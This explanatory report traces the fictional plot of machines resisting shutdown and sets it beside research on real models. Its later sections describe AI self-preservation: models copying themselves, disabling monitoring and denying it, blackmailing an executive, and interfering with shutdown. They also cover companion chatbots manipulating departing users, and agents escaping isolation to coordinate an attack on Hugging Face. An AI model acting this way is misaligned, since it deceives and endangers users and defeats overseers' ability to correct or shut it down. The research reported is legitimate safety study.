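James Cameron, who directed the first two *Terminator* films, takes the plot almost literally. He told Rolling Stone in 2025 that he still saw a danger of a *Terminator*-style apocalypse if armed forces combined AI with their weapons, including nuclear ones, because a war might move too fast for people to make the decisions. *Colossus* and the Skynet films are about this fear of nuclear command without humans. The fear can't explain the plot's whole appeal, though, because HAL and M3GAN are frightening without missiles.

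In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that once people have built a computer deeply enough into an organisation, they can't remove it without wrecking the organisation. Such a machine doesn't have to defend itself, because switching it off would do its users too much harm. Weizenbaum was writing about real computers, but some later stories work the same way. To delete Will, Max's virus has to knock out the world's electricity too, and the people who shut down much of the internet to stop Clippy mostly hurt themselves. The older stories fit his argument less well, since Bowman manages without HAL for the rest of the film.

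Čapek took the word "robot" from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour, and some scholars read the machines' uprising as a slave revolt. On this view, the audience's fear includes some guilt, because people who keep slaves have reason to expect a rebellion. *AI narratives*, a collection of essays on the history of imagined intelligent machines, discusses slavery, and one of its editors, Kanta Dihal, wrote a chapter on robots as enslaved minds. Radius, who wants no master, fits this reading well, but Colossus doesn't, because it starts giving orders almost as soon as Forbin switches it on.

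The guilt is hard to find in any data. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) asked people to imagine robots indistinguishable from humans in body and mind, and to say whether it would be wrong to harm such a robot, exploit it or let it die. Across the experiments, people tended to deny the robots human capacities, partly because this made it more comfortable to use them for unpleasant work. Slave owners have made the same excuse. It helps people avoid guilt, which is not quite the same as feeling it.

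In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang argued that technologists who fear an unstoppable AI are imagining something like their own companies. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that companies already behave like this. They pursue growth whatever it does to everyone else, and they can't step back and ask whether it is a good idea. He thought the technologists imagined such an AI because they couldn't conceive of moderation as a virtue.

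Chiang's argument fits Clippy and Sable, which hate nobody but always want more, much better than it fits HAL, who is frightened. It is also less reassuring than Chiang intended, because if companies do pursue one goal at everyone else's expense, that is a reason to worry about the goals of the machines they build.

Each theory fits some films and not others, and critics can choose which films to discuss. None of the theories is based on surveys or interviews with viewers.

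### Hopes that turn into fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave were more systematic. They surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
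| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its makers |

Each hope in the table can turn into the fear beside it when people lose control of the machine. The plot this report covers belongs mainly in the last row. Colossus, Skynet and the Entity all began as ways for one country to gain power over others, so their uprisings grew out of a hope that was never benign. M3GAN started out in the third row, as a perfect friend for a lonely child.

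Cave and Dihal drew their categories from the works they surveyed, so the pairs show what writers imagine. To find out what readers fear, they and Kate Coughlan asked a representative sample of the British public about all eight ideas. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of attitudes in eight countries, reports that a strong majority of the eight ideas caused more concern than excitement. The only exceptions were the hopes of an easier life and a longer life, so people were more worried than excited about dominance even when the researchers presented it as a hope.

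About a quarter of the British respondents thought AI meant robots, an idea that seems to come from films. But many also felt they had no say in how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies or governments, which is closer to Chiang's view than to Cameron's.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 Americans, representative of the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, to describe their fears about AI in their own words, then grouped the answers by theme. Asking directly about a robot uprising may have given people worries they didn't have before. Fewer job opportunities came up 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times and misinformation 55 times. AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth with 49 mentions, so at most 15% of the respondents raised it. AI gaining consciousness, which sets off the war in *Terminator 2*, came up 19 times.

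Loss of control is therefore a common fear, but much less common than fear of unemployment, which plays little part in these stories. *R.U.R.* is an exception, since its workmen smash robots. "Uncontrollable" could also describe a stock market run by programs nobody understands, rather than a machine that defends itself.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, found a similar mixture of concerns, mainly about job losses, privacy and loss of control. In one global survey it covers, 53% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. In another, 12% feared that very advanced AI would have catastrophic results. Several of these surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, when most people would have had to rely on fiction to imagine a machine that could argue with them.

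### Do the films cause the fear?

None of these surveys can show where the fear came from. It is difficult to compare people who have seen AI films with people who haven't, because so few haven't. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of a list of films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% of people said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

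The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to find out whether science fiction influences public opinion about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and journalists illustrate the subject with pictures from films. Young and Carpenter write in Good Authority, a political science magazine, that many people had claimed science fiction had this influence, but hardly anyone had tested the claim.

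Their survey experiment, published in 2018, asked Americans about autonomous weapons and about the films they had seen. Some people got the questions about popular culture first, so they had films in mind when they gave their opinion of the weapons, while others got those questions afterwards.

People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This is only a correlation. The films may have frightened them, people who were already worried may have chosen to watch such films, or some third trait may explain both.

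The order of the questions was random, so the results can show whether it had an effect. Being reminded of films made little difference to people in general, but it strengthened the link among those who had seen many. A reminder can therefore bring out a view that science fiction fans already have, but this doesn't show that films created that view.

Carpenter also checked whether the phrase "killer robots" frightens people by itself. Support for a ban was the same whether the survey called the campaign by its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, or described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that killer robots themselves scare people, and that campaigners were using a worry that already existed. The phrase did seem to affect news coverage. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners and attended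 their events. These are good ways to learn how activists use science fiction, but they can't show how it affects the public.

The most direct method is to show people a film. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film, and took measurements at two points in time. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots were. This is good evidence that a film can change how people think about a technology, although the change here was in understanding rather than fear.

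In an equivalent test of this plot, researchers would randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or something harmless, then ask them about AI some weeks later. This would measure only the effect of one more film on people who had probably seen several already. It would miss anything they picked up in childhood, or from jokes and headlines about Skynet.

Some critics worry about the effect anyway, as the title of Hermann's *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020) shows. A Royal Society report, based on four workshops in 2017 and 2018, discusses the limitations of the usual stories and how people who talk about AI in public might get beyond them. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that apocalyptic stories may damage confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction also lets the public examine its fears, then dismiss the unfounded ones and take seriously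 some that sounded far-fetched at first.

This last point is fair, though a story can make an event vivid without showing how likely it is, as *Terminator 3* does with Skynet's spread across millions of computers.

### A president and a parliament

The stories seem to reach people who write laws. One weekend in 2023, President Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI that placed requirements on the leading developers. According to Fortune (2023), Reed said that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

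Two days later, another Fortune article reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. But Reed had joked about a president who was already worried, and he hadn't credited the film with any part of the order.

Biden also had many other sources of information about AI. During the months of preparation, Fortune reported, his science advisers spent two meetings on AI and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. He questioned technology executives and civil society groups, and his last review of the order took 70 minutes instead of the scheduled 30. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but nobody can say what he would have signed without it. Its lesson also didn't obviously fit the order, because the Entity began as a government's cyber weapon and the order's best-known requirements were for private companies.

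In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission for laws on robots, chiefly on who should pay when one causes damage. The first paragraph of the resolution's reasoning mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robot as evidence that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines.

Three of those creations go badly wrong for the people around them, but Pygmalion falls in love with his statue and, in the usual version, marries her. The paragraph doesn't present any of them as a warning. A later paragraph mentions Asimov's Laws and says they must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can turn the Laws into computer code. The resolution also came with a model licence for designers, which asks them to build in obvious kill switches.

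The most disputed suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. This concerned compensation, not sympathy. More than 150 experts still objected in a 2018 open letter, complaining that science fiction had distorted the Parliament's idea of robots.

The letter may be right about the influence, but the quotations alone can't prove it. Politicians like to begin with a story that everybody knows, and the same people might have proposed the same rules without one. In both episodes fiction clearly gave officials something to talk about, but we can only guess how much it changed their decisions.

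### Turning off a robot that begs

People may fear a machine for some traits and sympathize with it for others. In the experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people read about an imaginary AI called Corion. In one version, Corion could never turn itself on. In another, it could do so whenever it liked, and recently had because a cool breeze had lowered the room's temperature. Other versions differed in whether Corion had feelings.

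Feelings did more than independence to make people think Corion deserved moral consideration, while independence did more to make it seem threatening. The machines in this plot often have both traits. HAL kills the crew on his own initiative and says he is afraid when Bowman disconnects him, so the film makes him seem both threatening and deserving of moral consideration.

Reading about a machine is different from having to switch one off. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that recreated HAL's shutdown on a small scale. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of guessing coloured codes, with a talking robot cat called iCat as a partner. The robot made clever suggestions to some people and stupid ones to others. It was also either polite, asking whether it might make a suggestion, or pushy,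 insisting that it was its turn.

The participants knew from their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, permanently erasing its memory and personality. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. The switch was a dial. As a participant turned it, the robot's speech slowed, as HAL's does, and if they turned it back, its speech sped up again.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but those with the clever, polite robot took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for those with the stupid, pushy one. Turning the dial took less than two seconds, so people spent nearly all of that time not turning it.

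The researchers took the delay as a sign that people saw the robot as partly alive. But two of the four groups had only eight people and the other two had eleven, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results "with great care". They also timed the 34.5-second delay from the order to switch the robot off, not from the end of its begging, so people may have taken longer partly because they were more inclined to let a polite robot finish its sentence.

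In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, Bartneck later said that people hesitate especially when the robot would lose its memory or personality. That is plausible, but his experiment couldn't test it, because every participant had been told that the loss was permanent. A version in which half the participants knew of a backup would be very useful for understanding this plot, because it might show whether people feel sorry for the robot in front of them or only for what would be lost for good.

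Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, gave people more of a choice. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot chatted with half of them, claiming to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, and only recorded the answers of the rest. A voice from a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to.

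Nao objected to being switched off with about half the participants. It said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would not brighten up again. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. People who switched the robot off waited an average of 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not, excluding the time it spent speaking.

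Liking the robot seems to have affected how bad people felt more than whether they switched it off. The chatty robot's jokes made people like it better, and those who liked it better felt more stressed afterwards, but they were not clearly more likely to spare it. One reason often given for the power of HAL's plea is that the audience has already spent much of the film with him. In this experiment, the plea worked without such long acquaintance.

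People took longest to switch off the businesslike robot that suddenly begged, averaging 14.4 seconds against 6.2 for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people needed time to make sense of the outburst because it contradicted everything they had seen of the robot. If so, the hesitation was at least partly puzzlement. The waits also varied so much that a few very slow people could have raised the average.

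### Other reasons to leave it on

In total, fourteen people left the robot on, including the one whose robot hadn't objected. Horstmann and colleagues asked them why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. Two were curious whether it would go on talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

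Compassion was the most common reason. Respecting the robot's will isn't quite the same, because someone can refuse to drag a guest out of the door without feeling sorry for him. The people who were afraid of doing something wrong may have been thinking of the equipment, since one of them said she wasn't sure how to operate the robot.

The wording of the loudspeaker message adds to the doubt. The researchers asked everyone to rate, on a scale from one to five, whether it had sounded like a request or a free choice, and the average answer was 2.9, close to the midpoint. A person who heard it as a free choice could leave the robot on without defying anybody.

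Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed that excuse by telling 106 people at the start to turn the robot off when they had finished working with it. The robot then asked them not to, and 33% did as it asked. This is close to the 30% in the earlier study, even though these participants had to disobey an instruction to do so.

Őrsi and colleagues found that people were more likely to leave the robot on if they had a better opinion of robots, or if they felt tense or uncomfortable about the unexpected request. The uncomfortable people may have done nothing because that was easiest, which left the robot on. The study had no comparison group whose robot stayed silent, so the 33% could include people who would have left it on anyway.

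The resistance also has limits when an experimenter presses people. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bartneck that copied Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, with a robot as the victim. Participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them gave it the strongest electric shock, compared with 40% in the matching version with a human victim. Bowman similarly tells HAL that he would like to hear the song but keeps turning the key.

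A machine can also upset people without begging. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) used an industrial robot arm that couldn't speak. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm leaned over and seemed to watch. The researcher then asked them to switch it off to stop it overheating. For half the students, all the arm's motors cut out at once and it collapsed. Seventeen of those 20 described this in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before the power went off, and 17 of those 20 said it was going to sleep or something equally peaceful.

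HAL's death is sadder because it is slow, while the robot arm's slow shutdown made its death easier to watch. The difference may be that the arm seemed to be going to sleep on its own, whereas Bowman takes HAL apart against his will. The result is awkward for anyone who treats pity as evidence about the machine, because both arms were the same model and did the same job, and whether people thought they had seen a death depended on a few seconds of animation.

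### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Chatbots have no bodies, and people who stop to think about it don't believe they feel much. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues, 2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI things. They judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They were more willing to hold AI responsible for harm, and rated a self-driving Tesla about as responsible as a chimpanzee. If people judged HAL the same way, they would blame him without pitying him.

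Giving the machine a body or a kinder tone doesn't reliably make people empathize with it. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) had people talk to a robot or a chatbot, with or without an empathetic tone, and then asked how many hours they would volunteer. Neither the body nor the tone seemed to draw much empathy.

Many companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, object when a user leaves. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who found that some manipulative replies to a goodbye increased users' activity on the app afterwards by up to 14 times. In an experiment described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted for 15 minutes, learned they could leave and had to send a farewell message. The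 chatbot then replied with a message meant to keep them there.

People who stayed in the chat did so mainly because they were curious about what the chatbot would say next, or because it had annoyed them and they wanted to answer back. They weren't enjoying themselves more. Ending a chat doesn't shut the chatbot down, but people in the robot experiments who lingered in front of a pleading machine may have had similar motives, rather than feeling sorry for it.

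Thousands of people protested a real shutdown in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts made under the hashtag #keep4o during nine days of the protest. One user wrote, "I lost Solace today." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% were about depending on it for work.

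Besides grieving, many users were angry that a company had taken away something they had chosen and paid for. Lai found that posts describing the loss of choice in the strongest terms were more likely to demand rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a later study, analyzes far more posts. Its largest group of themes, with 17,335 posts or about 30% of those the researchers could classify, combined users' experiences with GPT-4o and their opinions of how OpenAI had treated them.

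Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to post, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate. The protest can't show how most users felt, and some of those who lost a favourite tool would probably have complained as loudly about losing other software, such as a word processor.

It worked for a while. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, but in early 2026 it announced that it would end developers' access to the model that February. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety problem that a model tuned to be emotionally responsive can win users who then oppose its removal. GPT-4o didn't have to copy itself or threaten anyone to get its reprieve, and nothing in these studies suggests that it was trying to stay available.

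## Real language models in the same scene

Some language models have tried to prevent their own replacement, but only in tests that researchers designed to see whether they would. In one test, a model tried to copy itself to another computer. In another, models threatened the man who was about to switch them off. The company that ran the second test has since blamed this behavior on stories about evil AI.

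### A copy and a threat

In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of deception, reported on OpenAI's model o1. As Chin describes it, the researchers gave o1 a strong goal and let it find messages saying that its owners were unhappy with it and would soon replace it. o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of the tests, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5%. When the researchers later asked o1 what it had done, it denied everything or gave some other explanation 99% of the time.

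HAL had to read his crewmates' lips to learn their plans, while o1 only had to read the messages left for it. The copy would only have been stored, but on the server meant for the new model, so the company might have started it by mistake.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the other test in June 2025. It put sixteen models from several companies in charge of the email at a fictional firm. Each model read emails showing that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

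None of this involved copying. The models used a threat to one man's marriage as a deterrent, as Colossus did with a threat to a city. The threat was meant to stop Kyle, so it wasn't yet retaliation, but it would have become so if he had gone ahead and the model had written to his wife.

The 2% rate for escape and the 96% rate for blackmail come from different models in different situations, so comparing them doesn't show which behavior is more likely. Neither is an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately removed the milder options from its tests, and it said it had not seen such blackmail outside them.

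### What Hinton left out

The test that Geoffrey Hinton described to his London audience in July 2025 sounded much more like a film. He said that researchers told a chatbot they were going to replace it with a version on another server, then discovered that it had copied itself there. The science writer Amanda Gefter compared his account with Apollo's transcripts in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The researchers had told the model that it must promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. A company email then said that the firm had lost interest in renewable energy and was therefore shutting the model down. The email also included an explanation of how the model might copy itself.

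Gefter concluded that the chatbot cared about being shut down only because people had told it to, and she compared the test to improvised theatre. Hinton told her that he had taken the story from a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes how the company tested the model and what went wrong. So he may have meant a different test, though the detail about a copy on another server matches Apollo's. If he meant Apollo's test of o1, he also left out how rarely the model tried to copy itself.

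She suspects that companies publish such episodes because fear makes good advertising. Chin sees the opposite incentive, since Anthropic had every reason to hope its own model would behave. Both could be right, because the same result might impress an investor and put off a customer. The researchers also published their methods, so other people can at least check the stories based on their work.

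Gefter is right that Hinton's version leaves out most of what made the model act as it did. But the researchers told o1 how it could copy itself but didn't tell it to, and nobody told Claude to blackmail Kyle. Apollo presented its work as a test of capability. It wanted to know whether o1 would recognise scheming as a way to reach its goal, not how often it would scheme in ordinary use. Engineers also test other equipment under worse conditions than they expect it to meet.

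Even without the instruction to pursue its goal "at all costs", o1 still tried to disable its monitoring in a few tests, though less than 1% of them. In Anthropic's test, telling the models not to blackmail anyone made them do it less but didn't stop them. A user could plausibly say "at all costs" to an assistant, since plenty of managers say it to people.

Melanie Mitchell doubts that machines want to survive, but she told Gefter that she still worries about giving them access to somebody's bank account. Even if they are only playing a role, she said, the results could be catastrophic.

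Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Gefter also interviewed, thinks that survival can't begin as a subgoal. A living cell has to keep producing itself or it falls apart, so everything it does affects whether it continues. Nothing comparable happens to a chatbot that says the wrong thing. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude minded being shut down, and so not to pity it. It is a weaker reason not to worry about the blackmail, since a program could write the same letter without minding anything.

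Chin reports that Claude blackmailed Kyle much more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This seems to count against the comparison with theatre, because an actor who knows that the gun is a prop has no reason to hold back. But the result fits either reading, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, and a character in a thriller would also insist that the events were real.

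### The beginning of a dramatic story

On 8 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found the source of the blackmail. It blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*. In the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) were a little more careful, writing that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

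They had considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or Claude might have drawn a bad lesson from the rest of its later training. Or the safety training might have had a gap, where Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text from a vast collection.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the email test the model was working alone with software tools. They think its training gave it little guidance for that situation, so it treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as an AI typically would in such a story. The setting encouraged this, because most readers would expect trouble in an office with a secret affair, a deadline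 and one man who can shut down the AI.

Their best evidence for this detachment comes from changing the AI's name. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had another, randomly chosen name, though it still behaved badly quite often when the name was Claude. The safety training therefore seems to have been partly tied to a character called Claude, and to have affected the model less when it was playing someone else.

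That doesn't tell us which character the model was playing. It might respond to an unfamiliar name by playing HAL, or by playing an ambitious person who has found something useful in the boss's inbox. Blackmail over an affair is a common plot in stories about people, and none of the main machines described earlier does it. Colossus believed that Forbin had a mistress but never blackmailed him over it. The nearest case is Clippy, whose copies ruin the reputations of researchers who get too curious. Anthropic's researchers wrote the affair into the scenario, and the model may have drawn its motive from fiction about AI and its method from fiction about people.

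The models also gave reasons of their own. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model has been told to serve American interests, and it argues that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This is Omohundro's chess robot with a flag. The model might have worked the argument out from its instructions, as Omohundro predicted, or repeated it from one of the many web pages that explain it. (A model's written reasoning also isn't a reliable account of what made it act.)

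Elon Musk seems to have had the web pages in mind when he replied to Anthropic, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added, "Maybe me too." Thubron (2026) reported the exchange in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*. If Musk's joke is right, the causes of this behavior include nonfiction essays by people who were trying to prevent it.

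Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* accused Anthropic of blaming everybody who has ever written about AI for a fault in its own product. That criticism is fair to the slogan but less fair to the technical account, which is mostly about what was missing from Anthropic's training.

### Better stories

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away. Three of their results are easy to run together:

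| Extra training | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Average of three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
| Such examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | The same average | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories of well-behaved AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

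Researchers first showed Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempted the model to do. To their surprise, this made only a small difference. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also explained its reasons.

The third result can't be compared directly with the other two, because it has a different starting point and covers only blackmail. The examples in the first two rows also closely resembled the tests, while the stories in the third were not about blackmail or anything much like it. That makes the fall from 65% to 19% more impressive than it looks next to the fall from 22% to 3%. A language model wrote the stories when asked for fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

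Another set of about 12,000 stories portrayed AIs with good mental health. They set boundaries, coped with criticism of themselves and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, although many of them described only an awkward chat with a user.

The Next Web reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero in the test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 on situations built like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was nearly zero, but it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5, in situations unlike its training. Chin adds that Anthropic has since found other misconduct in its tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

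Ed Finn, who writes about imagination and technology, accepts the explanation from science fiction. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), he compares the models to toddlers whose parents tell them about every bad decision in history and hardly any good ones. He calls what the models read an "imagination diet".

A remedy can work without showing what caused the problem, so its success doesn't prove this idea, attractive as it is. A road safety course might stop a man from speeding whether he learned to speed from films, from his father or from being late for work. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical difficulty, such as a dispute over copyright. This worked as well as their largest set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, yet nobody has concluded that Claude blackmailed Kyle because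 it had read bad advice.

Stories that contained no blackmail still reduced blackmail in the test, so a model's general expectations about AIs affect what it does there. This makes Anthropic's account plausible. Testing it would require removing stories about evil machines from the training text and training a model from scratch.

### Taking HAL out of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came close to doing this. They compared four small language models trained on different text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering passages about other nonhuman intelligent beings; they mention HAL as an example. They trained the third on the ordinary text plus many invented documents about AIs behaving badly, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus documents about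 AIs behaving well. The added documents made up about 1% of the text.

The researchers then described thousands of situations and asked each model to choose between two actions. The bad action was one that would help an AI with almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. Some of the questions had matching documents among the additions, and others did not. These are the shares of bad choices before any training as an assistant:

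| What the model had read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's explanation. Models trained on much less text about AI made fewer bad choices on both sets of questions. But the filter removed news reports, safety research and Omohundro's argument as well as films, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from fiction. The added documents have the same problem, because they mixed research papers and news articles with science fiction and film plots. The filtered model also still made bad choices in more than a fifth of cases, despite having seen little fiction about AI.

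The third row shows a small effect. Extra documents about bad AIs raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51% on the questions they matched and did not change it on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so neither figure shows much of a preference. The fourth row shows a real preference, and a much larger effect than removing the bad examples had.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same training as assistants. The model pretrained on text about good AIs kept most of its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which weakens the case for keeping stories like *The Terminator* out of training data. The researchers suggest that a model may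 have to learn what bad behaviour is before later training can discourage it. However, the bad examples had a lasting effect on some models that were given them only near the end of pretraining.

These results all come from small models answering questions with two possible answers. The models weren't capable of running a company's email, and a model that picks the wrong answer might not behave the same way when it has to act. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run of each kind.

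### Stories about people

Any harm that stories do to a model could also come from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper, still sounding friendly, starts to give subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. In one conversation, the model trained on the full set gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user became rude.

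This is petty retaliation, and the model learned it from many stories that have no robots in them. That makes it more plausible that Claude's behavior came from stories about office blackmailers.

The researchers also found that some characters influence a model more than others. They trained another model, Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit, such as bringing up bees, and dismissive characters had a different one. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about half of the conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. When the researchers told the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

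If films and novels have the same effect, stories about polite machines would be the worst influence on a polite assistant. HAL would do more harm than Skynet, because he is courteous and useful for most of the voyage, while Skynet barely speaks. But these were thousands of plotless stories written for the purpose, and the models were trained on them last. HAL could have a much smaller effect on a model trained on his story along with a large part of the internet.

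### Learning to get round obstacles

Chin summarises an undramatic test by Palisade Research, a laboratory that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Models solved a series of maths problems and were warned that asking for the next one would cause their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown. Later, with stricter instructions, xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

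Palisade's researchers suspect that the cause is the later training, in which models earn rewards for correct answers in maths and programming. A model rewarded for getting around obstacles may treat a shutdown as another obstacle. This explains o3's behaviour better than science fiction does. All these companies presumably train on much the same internet text, including the stories about HAL, so such large differences between their models probably come from what each company does afterwards.

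The two companies whose models blackmailed Kyle most often also had the best-behaved models here. This fits Anthropic's hypothesis fairly well, because a maths test doesn't resemble a thriller. There may be two separate problems, one that appears in dramatic scenes and another when something gets in the way of a model reaching a right answer.

The second explanation doesn't account for Palisade's finding that models resisted more when told that they would never run again. A permanent shutdown is no bigger an obstacle to the next maths problem than a temporary one, but it matters more to a model with longer plans, or to one playing a character who is afraid to die.

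The two explanations can also work together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research in which Anthropic's scientists found that misconduct could spread from cheating on tasks to other kinds of behaviour. It stopped spreading when the models read documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. On this account, a model learns to cheat from rewards, and learns from its reading what sort of character a cheat is. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods wouldn't prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

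### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing these agents on computer security problems and had put each in its own closed-off environment. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them still made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

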